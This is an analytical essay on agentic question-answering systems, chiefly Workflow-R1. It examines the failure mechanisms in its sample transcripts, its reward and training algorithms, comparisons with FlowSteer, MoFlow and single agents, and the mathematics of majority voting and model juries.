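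The two routes overlap partly for historical reasons. Ptolemy founded the dynasty that ruled Egypt from Alexandria and ended with Cleopatra, so a search that mistakenly follows Cleopatra still leads to Alexander's burial place. The confusion of names may also have an ancient basis. The name Cleophis appears only in Latin texts written after the time of the emperor Augustus, and some scholars have suggested that Roman authors invented it to recall Cleopatra.

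The controller also took an example in Review's feedback as the answer. The feedback included a request to specify which of Cleopatra's husbands the question meant, and it mentioned Mark Antony only as an example. The controller did not address that request and wrote that it was now confident.

### Claudia Wells and Judge Doom: extra calls change nothing

In the remaining two transcripts, the first call produced the accepted answer and the later calls did not change it. One question asks about the actor who voiced the dog Chance in *Homeward Bound*, and specifically who played his character's girlfriend in *Back to the Future*. The other asks what role in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* was played by another actor who, like Jackie Coogan on television, had played a particular *Addams Family* character.

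| Question | Call | Result | Leading answer afterwards | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Back to the Future* | AnswerGenerate | Claudia Wells, by way of Michael J. Fox | Claudia Wells | the executor's memory, with every link stated |
| | Review | the name is correct but the reply lacks context | Claudia Wells | unchanged |
| | Revise | the same name in a full sentence | Claudia Wells | unchanged |
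| *Roger Rabbit* | AnswerGenerate | Judge Doom | Judge Doom | the executor's memory, with a link missing |
| | ScEnsemble, with one candidate | a request for more candidates | Judge Doom | unchanged |
| | MultiAnswerGenerate | Judge Doom, three times | Judge Doom | the same executor's memory |

Because of a misunderstanding, the controller sent the answer "Claudia Wells" to Review to check whether Fox's character in *Back to the Future* was the same character as Chance, which has no bearing on the question. Review went through the links and confirmed the name, but still called for a more "comprehensive" solution. Revise then produced a sentence that repeated most of the question and would have scored 0 on exact match. The controller's final answer was correct partly because it disregarded the revision and returned to the original two words. Neither operator mentioned that Elisabeth Shue took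 over the girlfriend's part in the two sequels, which was the one real complication.

In the *Roger Rabbit* case, the executor's reasoning did not support its answer. The correct reasoning is that Coogan played Uncle Fester on television, Christopher Lloyd played Fester in the 1991 film, and Lloyd had played Judge Doom in 1988. The executor named Lloyd and Judge Doom but wrote that there was "no direct connection" between Lloyd and Coogan's role, and it never mentioned the 1991 film. The controller's summary, as worded, added another error by giving the part of Judge Doom to Coogan, who had died four years before *Roger Rabbit* came out.

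The controller next tried ScEnsemble with a single candidate. When that failed, it called MultiAnswerGenerate to get another answer for comparison. It received the same answer three times, so it had nothing to compare. It took the fact that "all three answers are the same" as a reason for confidence. The results didn't include any reasoning, so the controller could not check whether any of the three samples had found the missing link.

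In the Asher transcript, the executor responded in all six samples that it could not name Asher's father, but the controller kept querying it. The controller treated agreement among samples as decisive when they supported an answer, but not when they supported abstention.

### Nine failure mechanisms

Most of these errors could occur with other questions. The table names each type and lists a check that the controller, or someone testing the agent, could use to expose it.

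| Mechanism | What happens | Examples | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection | Review rejects a correct draft because the executor does not recall the fact | Noriega | send Review the snippets along with the draft |
| Suggested rival | a name in the criticism becomes a candidate or an answer without evidence | Thatcher, Alexandria | search for the new name together with the clue |
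| Decoy candidates | the controller adds weak alternatives, so that choosing its favourite looks like confirmation | "Chicago Mob Hit" | search for evidence of the favourite |
| Recall in place of research | the executor answers a request to find something from memory | Patrice Leconte, Juba II | ask for a source and open it |
| Mistaken identity | the executor replaces an obscure person with a famous one | Cleophis | establish who the person was before asking anything else |
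| Repeated asking | the controller repeats a call until a refusal turns into a guess | Jacob | send Review some wrong names too |
| Empty revision | Review objects to the wording of a correct answer | Claudia Wells | have Review judge fact and wording separately |
| Agreement as proof | identical replies from one model count as confirmation | Judge Doom | ask about each link separately |
| Masked error | a false step does not change the final answer | Leconte, Cleophis, the missing link to Lloyd | mark the steps as well as the answer |

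False rejection matters most for an agent that can search, because it can override good evidence. In the pineapple transcript, a false rejection put Thatcher on the list for ScEnsemble. If she had been slightly more plausible to the executor, the agent would probably have answered "Margaret Thatcher" even though its transcript contained five results about Noriega. An empty revision usually wastes only a call or two, unless the controller submits the longer wording.

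Masked errors make the other mechanisms hard to detect from test scores, because exact match checks only the final answer. A user who just wants to know where Cleophis's husband was buried may not care, but one who also reads the explanation would believe that Cleophis married Mark Antony, or that Patrice Leconte directed *The Accompanist*.

Lucky successes also affect training. The executor stays fixed, so they cannot make it confuse Cleophis with Cleopatra more often. But if an attempt like the Cleophis one scored above the other attempts at the same question, the controller would become slightly more likely to adopt a reviewer's passing example as its answer.

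### How much self-correction the transcripts contain

Kong and colleagues interpret their examples much more favourably. They describe "deep reflective capabilities" and an agent that calls Review to validate uncertain search results. They say that when an operator fails, the agent tries another strategy instead of stalling, and that this "rational persistence" lets it correct itself. They also report that the agent reflects on its mistakes when it receives a format warning.

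The seven transcripts support parts of this account. The controller never stalled, and both times ScEnsemble's output called for more candidates, it ran a suitable operator. When Review's output recommended replacing Noriega with Thatcher, the controller searched again instead of just making the change, which a program that always ran Revise after Review could not have done. The Asher transcript is the best example of useful persistence. MultiAnswerGenerate returned refusals there, and if the three answers in AFlow's fixed program for HotpotQA had been those refusals, ScEnsemble would have had nothing else to choose from.

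The claim that the agent corrects itself is harder to support. In the pineapple case, the uncertain search result pointed to the right man, and the call to Review introduced the error that the agent then had to overcome. The general format warning doesn't appear in any of the eight transcripts. The nearest equivalent is ScEnsemble's request for more candidates, and neither recovery led to the comparison the controller was meant to make. One produced three non-answers, and the other produced three copies of the answer the controller already had. In three of the seven transcripts, the controller had its final answer after the first call and made seven more calls without improving it.

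Self-correction should mean replacing a wrong answer with a right one for a good reason. Only the Cleophis transcript shows feedback turning a wrong draft into an accepted answer, and that change was based on mistaken identity. The Asher transcript comes closest to self-correction, but the agent had no wrong answer to correct. It went from no answer to a guess, and Review then found a good reason for the guess.

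The transcripts are also presumably selected successes, as is common when researchers illustrate a method. All eight, four from each version, end in an accepted answer. If Kong and colleagues had picked them at random, the chance of that would be about one in 1,300 (0.507⁴ × 0.331⁴), based on the two versions' average scores. The transcripts show that a reviewer can reject a correct answer, but not how often this happens or how often the rejection prevails.

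Measuring that would require running the same questions with and without Review and counting the answers that change in each direction. Kong and colleagues compared executors, training algorithms, and versions with and without Search, but did not report a version without Review, Revise or ScEnsemble.

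## The view that operator feedback lets the agent correct itself

Eight transcripts can't show whether feedback helps an agent on average. The wider case for feedback rests on an argument about planning and on scores from thousands of questions, and the argument is more convincing than the scores.

### Why reading each result should help

Kong and colleagues describe systems like AFlow as "open-loop", an engineering term for devices that act without measuring the effect. A toaster on a timer is open-loop because it runs for the same time whether or not the bread is burning. Similarly, a workflow written in advance can't adapt when a search returns nothing useful, unless the program has a branch for that case. Workflow-R1's controller gets feedback as it works, so it can reword a failed query, look up an unexpected name or give up on an unpromising idea. In the "Kevin Scale" attempt, none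 of the five results from the first search named the scale's originator, and a plan with a single search would have ended there.

The benefit should grow with the number of facts a question needs. Suppose a search finds a given fact 60% of the time, and a reworded search finds half of the facts that the first search missed. Retrying each failed search once then raises the chance of finding one fact from 60% to 80%, and the chance of finding two facts from 36% to 64%.

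A more general argument for feedback is that the best possible controller that reads results does at least as well as the best fixed plan, because it is free to ignore the results. But that doesn't guarantee the same for a controller with 7 billion parameters and limited training. The retry in the example helps only if the controller can tell a failed search from a successful one, and in the pineapple attempt the controller abandoned the right name because of a mistaken review.

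AFlow also uses feedback, but it does so while designing the workflow. Zhang and colleagues describe a search on grade-school mathematics problems in which the model writing the workflows added a step that reviewed answers and changed them without further reasoning. Accuracy fell, so AFlow recorded the change as a failure and built its best workflow from other versions. AFlow could detect that the review step was harmful because it had the correct answers for comparison. Workflow-R1 has correct answers only during training. When it answers new questions, its feedback is a search result or another model's assessment, and it has to use what it learned in training to decide which feedback to accept.

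### What an attempt earns in training

The reward for an attempt is its exact-match score, minus 0.5 if tags are misplaced or 1 if a tag is missing. A correct answer with misplaced tags therefore earns 0.5, more than the 0 for a well-formatted wrong answer.

Training compares the eight attempts at each question with each other. The advantage of attempt i measures how far its reward, rᵢ, lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations:

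Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct and all eight are well formatted. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the controller's choices in the two correct attempts more likely and its choices in the other six less likely.

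If one of the six wrong attempts also lacks a tag, its reward drops to −1. The correct attempts then have advantages of about +1.46, the well-formatted wrong ones −0.21 and the badly formatted one −1.88. Most of the penalty falls on the formatting error, which is useful early in training but teaches the controller nothing about evidence. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the reward provides no training signal for that question. Training therefore depends on questions that the controller answers correctly only some of the time.

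Comparing attempts within a group also limits what the controller can learn about a particular operator. Suppose that in the example with two correct attempts, all eight called Review straight after searching. The two successes push the controller towards that call with a combined strength of 2 × 1.73, or about 3.5, and the six failures push it away with 6 × 0.58, also about 3.5, so the effects roughly cancel. To learn whether Review helps, the controller needs some attempts with it and some without. The prompt's requirement for unusual combinations may help produce that mix.

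### GSsPO and its two rivals

Kong and colleagues introduce a training algorithm called Group Sub-sequence Policy Optimization (GSsPO). It modifies two existing methods, GRPO and GSPO, which use the same advantage but group the controller's words differently.

All three methods track how much an update has already changed the controller. For each token, a word or part of a word, let ρ be the probability that the updated controller assigns to it divided by the probability under the controller that wrote it. A value of 1.5 means that the token has become 50% more likely. GRPO uses ρ separately for every token. GSPO takes the geometric mean of ρ over the entire attempt. GSsPO takes it over one turn, meaning one piece of reasoning and the operator call or answer that follows it:

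r(s) = (product of ρ over the tokens in turn s)^(1/|s|), where |s| is the number of tokens in the turn

The training objective multiplies this ratio by the advantage, but limits the effect of ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. An attempt with a positive advantage stops raising the probability of a turn once that turn's ratio has passed 1.2. The limit keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the controller too much at once.

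For example, a successful attempt might have a short turn of 50 tokens and a long turn of 150. Half of the tokens in the short turn have become 50% more likely, and every other token in the attempt is as likely as before.

| Method | Ratio for the short turn | Effect of the limit | Weight of the short turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.5 for 25 tokens, 1.0 for the other 25 | stops encouraging 25 tokens | one quarter |
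| GSPO | 1.05, shared with the long turn | none | one quarter |
| GSsPO | 1.22 | stops encouraging the whole short turn | one half |

The last column follows from how each method averages. GRPO and GSPO average over tokens, so longer turns count for more. GSsPO averages within each turn and then across turns, so a brief search request counts as much as a page of reasoning. Kong and colleagues argue that this matches the decisions the controller makes and keeps verbosity from distorting training.

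They also criticise GSPO because a single signal for a whole attempt "fails to differentiate effective reasoning steps from erroneous ones". GSsPO calculates a separate ratio for every turn, but it doesn't fix this problem because every turn in an attempt still has the same advantage. If the pineapple attempt were one of two successes in its group of eight, the turns that requested the misleading review and accepted its objection would have an advantage of +1.73, the same as the search that found Noriega's nickname. The controller would become more likely to request such reviews and accept their objections.

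The argument for a shared advantage is that errors average out over training, which covers about 156,000 attempts (38 batches of 512 questions, with eight attempts each). If believing bad reviews often leads to wrong answers, it will be more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, and the controller should gradually learn to avoid it. This works for common, harmful habits but poorly for rare mistakes or habits that seldom change the final answer, such as treating three identical replies from one model as proof.

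Kong and colleagues compared the three methods on four of the seven question sets.

| Version and method | NQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Search, GRPO | 26.5% | 60.0% | 26.9% | 8.3% |
| Without Search, GSPO | 28.3% | 60.9% | 27.2% | 9.1% |
| Without Search, GSsPO | 30.1% | 61.2% | 27.4% | 9.5% |
| With Search, GRPO | 43.0% | 73.0% | 45.6% | 20.5% |
| With Search, GSPO | 45.7% | 73.1% | 45.0% | 20.4% |
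| With Search, GSsPO | 43.5% | 73.3% | 46.1% | 21.5% |

GSsPO beats GRPO in all eight comparisons, usually by about a point or less. Its advantage over GSPO almost disappears when the agent can search: GSsPO averages 46.1% on these sets and GSPO averages 46.05%. The table gives one score for each method and doesn't show how scores vary across repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Grouping words by turn is a sensible refinement, but it contributes much less than the choice of operators.

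### Scores with two executors

The main results allow a more direct test of the view. The table shows average exact-match scores over all seven sets.

| System | Executor: Qwen2.5-32B | Executor: DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, answer only | 24.3% | 34.7% |
| One call with written reasoning | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| AFlow | 32.1% | 45.4% |
| Workflow-R1 | 33.1% | 50.0% |
| Workflow-R1 with Search | 50.7% | 51.1% |

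With Qwen2.5-32B, choosing operators one at a time instead of fixing them in advance adds one point on average. Most of that gain comes from NQ, one of the two sets that supplied Workflow-R1's training questions, where it leads AFlow by 5.1 points. On the five sets it did not train on, its average lead is 0.3 points, partly because it scores lower on Bamboogle. If Workflow-R1 had been trained with GRPO instead of GSsPO, it would have been slightly behind AFlow on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

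The best evidence for this view comes from the runs with DeepSeek V3.2 as the executor. In those runs, Workflow-R1 beats AFlow on every set, by 4.6 points on average and by 4.8 points on the five unfamiliar sets. Kong and colleagues conclude that complex workflows need a strong executor to realise their potential. That is plausible, since a controller that acts on feedback benefits more when the feedback is accurate. It also means that the loop can't make up for a weak executor. A single call to DeepSeek V3.2 with written reasoning scored 42.8%, while the whole loop with Qwen2.5-32B and no search scored 33.1%.

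The effect of Search suggests that most of the gains come simply from access to missing facts. Adding Search to the version with Qwen2.5-32B raised its score by 17.6 points. Replacing Qwen2.5-32B with DeepSeek V3.2, without adding Search, raised it by 16.9 points. Doing both helped hardly more than doing either one, as would be expected if search results and a larger model's memory largely supply the same facts. If so, how the controller arranges its calls matters less than whether the fact is available anywhere in the loop.

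With DeepSeek V3.2, Search adds only 1.1 points, and nearly all of the net gain comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which rises from 54.8% to 62.1%. The TriviaQA score falls from 76.5% to 74.9%, a loss of about 180 questions. The test set is large enough that the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the drop, though variation between training runs could. Kong and colleagues don't explain it. The 7B controller may sometimes select an irrelevant snippet over a correct answer in the executor's memory, or the loss of MultiAnswerGenerate may be responsible. The score also falls on Bamboogle, by six questions.

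The version with Search scored 50.7% with one executor and 51.1% with the other, though one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, is far more knowledgeable. If the executor's reviews and drafts often decided the final answer, a better executor should have made more difference. It seems more likely that the controller takes most of its answers from the search results and that the executor's feedback seldom improves them.

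### The comparison with Search-R1

The natural way to test the extra operators is to compare Workflow-R1 with an agent that can only search. Kong and colleagues use Search-R1 (Bowen Jin and colleagues, 2025), which trains a single model to alternate between reasoning and searching, with no reviewer or separate executor. Its better version averaged 39.6% on the seven sets, 11.1 points below Workflow-R1 with Search.

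The comparison between Workflow-R1 and Search-R1 is uneven. Workflow-R1 combines a 7-billion-parameter controller with a 32-billion-parameter executor and queries a web search engine. Kong and colleagues' tables don't give a model size or search source for Search-R1, but Jin and colleagues built it around Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018. The web has material that such a copy lacks, including quiz pages like the one that came up first for the pineapple question.

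The size of the executor is probably not the main reason for the gap, since replacing it with a much larger one barely changed Workflow-R1's score. The search source is a more likely reason, but it may not explain the whole gap. NQ and 2WikiMultiHopQA both draw on Wikipedia, yet Workflow-R1 leads the better of the two Search-R1 versions by 0.6 points on NQ and by 21.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The search engine's page ranking could account for part of that difference, as could better use of several searches in a row. A version of Workflow-R1 with Search as its only operator, trained and tested on the same search engine, would separate these causes. Without that comparison, the 11-point lead is evidence for the system as a whole rather than for feedback from reviewers.

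### FlowSteer: feedback while building the workflow

*FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), developed at about the same time as Workflow-R1, also makes its decisions turn by turn, but it uses them to build an explicit workflow like AFlow's for each question. In each turn, a trained controller with 8 billion parameters adds, deletes or changes one operator, and the software checks the edit, runs it and reports the result. When the controller finishes, an executor runs the completed workflow and produces the answer. The controller can't answer by itself, and the researchers credit this restriction with part of FlowSteer's advantage over Workflow-R1, whose controller, in their reproduction, "tended to answer prematurely on complex tasks".

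With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, FlowSteer beat a reproduction of Workflow-R1 on 11 of 12 test sets and tied it on the other. The size of its lead varied with the kind of task.

| Test sets | Average lead of FlowSteer over Workflow-R1 |
|---|---|
| Four question-answering sets | 3.7 points |
| Four mathematics sets | 4.4 points |
| Four programming sets | 14.6 points |

Each question-answering set had 128 questions, so FlowSteer led by four to six questions on each. A lead that small could easily be chance on any one set, though FlowSteer led on all four. Its much larger lead on programming fits the difference in feedback, since test results are more reliable than a reviewer's judgment of a trivia answer.

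These question-answering scores are also a poor measure of how well the agent finds evidence. GPT-4o-mini alone answered 63.3% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, whereas the stronger DeepSeek V3.2 answered 29.9% correctly in Kong and colleagues' tests. The models in the FlowSteer tests probably received the relevant Wikipedia passages with each question, and FlowSteer's list of operators doesn't include a search.

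FlowSteer's reward has a feature that bears directly on the value of reviewing. It checks whether a workflow includes a verifying operator, ends with a formatting step, uses at least three different operators, and contains a branch, a loop or parallel steps. The full reward is

R = −1 + D + (answer score, but only if D = 1)

where D is the combined result of the checks and is at most 1. A correct answer from a workflow with no verifying operator therefore earns less than 0, while a wrong answer from a workflow that passes every check earns exactly 0. Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed this to prevent shortcuts. But it means that the controller can't learn from training that a question needs no reviewer, so its frequent use of reviewers is no evidence that they help.

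One FlowSteer experiment isolates the effect of reacting to feedback by comparing the full system with a single fixed workflow and with a version trained without the reward for branches, loops and parallel steps.

| Version | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ | Average of 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 72.7% | 69.5% | 53.1% | 63.1% |
| FlowSteer without the reward for control structures | 68.8% | 76.6% | 53.9% | 64.2% |
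| Full FlowSteer | 78.1% | 79.7% | 54.7% | 72.4% |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues emphasise that the reduced version still beats the fixed workflow, which shows that feedback helps without the extra reward. But the margin is only 1.1 points, and the reduced version does worse on HotpotQA. Most of the full system's lead depends on a hand-written rule in the reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the controller learns from this rule to use feedback well, or whether the structures it requires are useful even if the controller doesn't react to anything.

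FlowSteer's gains also required more model calls. On TriviaQA it averaged 9.4 calls per question and scored 8.6 points higher than a single call to GPT-4o-mini. On HotpotQA it averaged 13.6 calls and scored 14.8 points higher.

### MoFlow: cost and reliability as well as accuracy

Price matters more in the tests in *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026). The system also builds workflows edit by edit, but it searches for a range of designs that trade accuracy against cost, speed, consistency between runs and robustness to rewording. A user can then choose a cheap workflow or an accurate one without running a new search.

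Lu and colleagues score each method by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs its workflows cover. If accuracy and cost were the only goals, a workflow would cover a rectangle whose sides are its accuracy and the money it saves compared with a very expensive alternative. Several good workflows at different prices cover more of the space than one. The two versions of MoFlow averaged 24.0 and 24.4 over six benchmarks, against 20.4 for AFlow and 13.7 for FlowSteer. On difficult HotpotQA questions, FlowSteer scored 9.7 and AFlow 18.6. The researchers had to adapt AFlow and FlowSteer to goals neither was designed for, so the result doesn't contradict FlowSteer's higher accuracy, but it does show that the ranking can reverse once extra calls count against a system.

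MoFlow also provides evidence against customising a workflow for each question. Lu and colleagues compared one search for a whole set of questions with a separate small search for every question. The per-question workflows used 1.1 to 1.6 times as many tokens per problem and up to 6.6 times as many calls, with no gain on the other measures. They also overfitted the questions used in the search. On new questions, their hypervolume fell to as little as 28% of its earlier value, while the shared workflows kept at least 66%.

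This finding weakens one part of the case for Workflow-R1, but not the central part. MoFlow makes all its edits before the finished workflow is used on a new question, so the test doesn't measure the value of rewording a failed search halfway through. The finding suggests that different questions from one set rarely need different plans, though they may still need different responses when a plan fails.

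### Can one agent do the same work?

Koo, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) write in *Dynamic Expert Pruning for Multi-Agent Systems* that it is "actively debated" whether several cooperating agents beat one well-instructed agent. In their tests, the AFlow workflows scored higher than a single agent, but higher scores alone can't settle the debate, because the workflows usually use more computation. Kong and colleagues' Qwen2.5-32B reached 30.4% when it answered five times and kept the most frequent answer, which leaves a gain of less than three points that Workflow-R1's operators could account for.

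Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, recorded both accuracy and token use. They gave GPT-4.1 the same tools in seven arrangements and ran each three times on ten benchmarks, including 400 HotpotQA questions. Their single agent reads each result before it acts again, as Workflow-R1's controller does, but has no panel of reviewers or debaters.

| Arrangement | HotpotQA | All ten benchmarks | Tokens, compared with the single agent |
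|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 69.8% | 79.7% | 1.27 times |
| LLM-Debate | 66.7% | 74.7% | 1.39 times |
| Jarvis | 64.4% | 69.3% | 0.36 times |
| Single agent | 63.1% | 76.7% | 1 |
| ChatEval | 59.7% | 74.9% | 4.34 times |
| AutoGen | 58.8% | 67.9% | 0.49 times |
| CAMEL | 55.4% | 68.6% | 0.33 times |

Three of the six multi-agent arrangements beat the single agent on HotpotQA, but only EvoAgent, which gradually improves its agents' instructions, beat it overall. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and did worse on both measures. The test didn't strictly equalize token use, because Fu and colleagues limited the steps in each run of an agent rather than total tokens. A single agent given 27% more tokens might have closed some of the gap to EvoAgent.

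ChatEval's results on grade-school mathematics show how extra discussion can do harm. Fu and colleagues compared the opening answer of its "Math Expert" with the final answer on 371 problems. The answer went from right to wrong on 36 problems and from wrong to right on only 6. In one case, several agents still had the correct answer in their replies, but it was lost before the final output. These were mathematics problems, but a correct trivia answer, "Manuel Noriega", was nearly lost in the same way.

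Jarvis, an arrangement that follows a fixed series of stages, did best on GAIA, a test of 165 harder tasks that need searching, files and other tools. It solved 46.7% of the tasks in a single run, against 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. So a good fixed procedure can beat a flexible controller even when results are unpredictable, perhaps because it keeps the controller from straying from the task.

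Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, had one model act out an entire workflow in a single conversation, adding the instructions for each role, such as reviewer, as its turn came. When the original workflow used the same model for every role, the single agent performed about as well as the separate agents. It also cost less, because a model can reuse its stored calculations for text it has already processed. If three steps each add 1,000 tokens to a shared history, separate agents process 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, or 6,000 in total, while a single agent processes only the 3,000 new ones.

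This result suggests that "reviewer" and "reviser" are often just further instructions to the same model, not independent sources of correction. It doesn't apply directly to Workflow-R1, which uses different models as controller and executor and shows each operator little of the conversation. If everything ran in a single conversation, the model reviewing "Manuel Noriega" would see the search results and no longer have to judge the name from memory.

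## The view that agreement among answers is a sign of truth

An agent can also test an answer by voting. It answers the question several times, or has several models answer it, and keeps the most common answer. The argument for voting is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so separate attempts are more likely to agree on the right one. Unlike review, voting doesn't need a model that can recognise a mistake.

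### The mathematics of a majority

The argument dates back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about groups choosing between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, and that voters are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, extra voters make the majority less reliable.

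For an odd number of votes n, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n votes are correct. With five votes and p = 0.6, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68%. Fifteen votes give 79%. At p = 0.4, five votes give 32% and fifteen give 21%.

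The theorem applies to one question at a time, so a model's average score isn't enough to predict how much voting will help. A model that averages 60% might have an 80% chance on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. Five votes would then raise the first half to 94% and lower the second to 32%, for an average of 63%. If the model had a 60% chance on every question, the average would rise to 68%. If it always gets the same 60% of questions right and misses the rest, voting changes nothing.

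### Questions with many possible answers

Most trivia questions are open-ended, so voters can give any answer. The winner needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any other answer, so a right answer can win with well under half the votes. Suppose a model correctly names Manuel Noriega in 40% of its attempts at the pineapple question. Whether that answer wins depends on how the other 60% are split among other answers. The table gives the chance that the right answer wins, assuming that votes are independent and ties are broken at random.

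| How the votes tend to fall | 1 vote | 5 votes | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 40% for one wrong name | 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 40% right, 60% for one wrong name | 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 40% right, 60% for wrong names that never repeat | 40% | 71% | over 99% |
| 40% right, 45% for one wrong name, 15% for names that never repeat | 40% | 45% | 42% |

In the last row, five votes help slightly because they filter out the scattered names. Beyond that, extra votes make the popular wrong name more likely to win, and with a thousand votes the right answer would win only about 4% of the time.

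*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the optimistic case that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still reach the right answer by voting if its wrong answers are diverse. That is correct, but the guide also says that voting accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, which the second and fourth rows contradict. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) defines "backfire" as 64 votes doing worse than one on a problem, and reports that small models backfire on most of the hard science problems in its test.

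A vote's accuracy can depend greatly on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example in which a pool of responses to one question includes 12 wrong ones. A vote among responses drawn from the pool is right 20.5% of the time if those 12 all agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. A researcher who records only which responses were correct can't tell these two cases apart.

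### Putting different wordings together

A right answer can also lose the vote because it is worded in different ways, as happened with the three "William" answers in the "Kevin Scale" example. A similar problem seems to affect agents that vote on which action to take on a website. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), success on one benchmark fell from 22.6% with a single candidate action to 15.1% with a vote among 20, probably because actions with the same meaning but different wording split the vote. On another benchmark, success rose from 38.8% to 43.2% with ten candidates and was no higher with 20.

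The simplest remedy is to normalise the answers before counting them, as exact match does before marking. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses a strict rule of this kind to group the answers of search agents. Such a rule takes little computation and rarely merges different answers, but it counts "Noriega" and "Manuel Antonio Noriega" as two answers. A language model can recognise that both names refer to the same man. Kotelnikova, Byzov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Teams Play What?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to group quiz answers by meaning. A third approach turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the response closest to the others. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, trained a model to do this, adding at most 0.9% to the running time.

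Looser grouping carries the opposite risk of merging different answers. "George Bush" could be either of two presidents, and if the program counts votes for the father and the son together, the winner could be a man whom most attempts did not name. Even with perfect grouping, the program has to choose one wording from the winning group, and under exact match that choice can decide whether the answer scores 1 or 0.

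### Self-consistency and its successor

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) made voting a standard technique for language models. Wang and colleagues proposed that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. They tested this by taking a vote among 40 worked solutions to each problem. The table shows their results with PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022.

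| Test | Content | One solution | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA | algebra with multiple-choice answers | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA | yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| ARC-challenge | school science | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 79.0% | 80.7% |

The gains are much larger in mathematics than on tests of knowledge, although the mathematics scores had more room to rise. Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned a higher probability. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than a plain count of answers, because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

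Self-consistency needs answers that a program can compare. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, removed this requirement by showing a model all the responses and asking it to select the most consistent one. With eight responses, the method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for an exact count of matching answers. They also tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with free-form answers that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The method raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7% for Google's PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for gpt-3.5-turbo.

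The drawback is that a language model counts less reliably than a program. When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of responses to 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell, and they suggest imperfect counting as one reason. Oh and Lee also report that the method loses accuracy on short answers. For trivia, grouping the answers and counting them is therefore probably safer than asking a model to judge the consensus. Workflow-R1's ScEnsemble asks for the "best" answer, which is even further from counting.

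### Juries of different models

A jury of models from different companies should share fewer mistakes than repeated samples from one model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu selected one by self-consistency and, separately, one by the jury's vote. For the vote, each of the four models solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or the other models' work, and the majority answer determined which candidate to select.

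The tests covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, but not trivia. The last column below comes from a related experiment in which the jury answered only when all four models agreed.

| Test | Self-consistency | Jury | Accuracy of unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 30 competition mathematics problems | 36.7% | 56.7% | 100% |
| MATH-500, 500 mathematics problems | 95.2% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
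| GPQA, 198 graduate science questions | 33.3% | 35.9% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, 1,000 questions on many subjects | 43.8% | 46.2% | 70.2% |

The 20-point gain on AIME is only six problems, but other results support it. On 674 olympiad problems, the jury led by 7.2 points. More samples from one model did not close the gap on AIME. A vote among 32 solutions from Qwen3-235B reached 43.3%, while one solution from each of the four models reached 70.0%. Stronger members do not fully explain the jury's lead, because a panel of different models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME when Liu matched the panels for size and for the accuracy of their members.

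The knowledge tests are closer to trivia, and the case for juries is weaker there. The lead on GPQA is five questions, which could be chance. The scores are also surprisingly low for models of this strength, given that guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%. Unanimous answers were still more likely to be right, but about three in ten were wrong on MMLU-Pro. This is partly because each question lists only ten options, which makes it easier for models to choose the same wrong one. Open trivia questions don't limit the possible answers in this way, though models may still agree on a famous wrong name.

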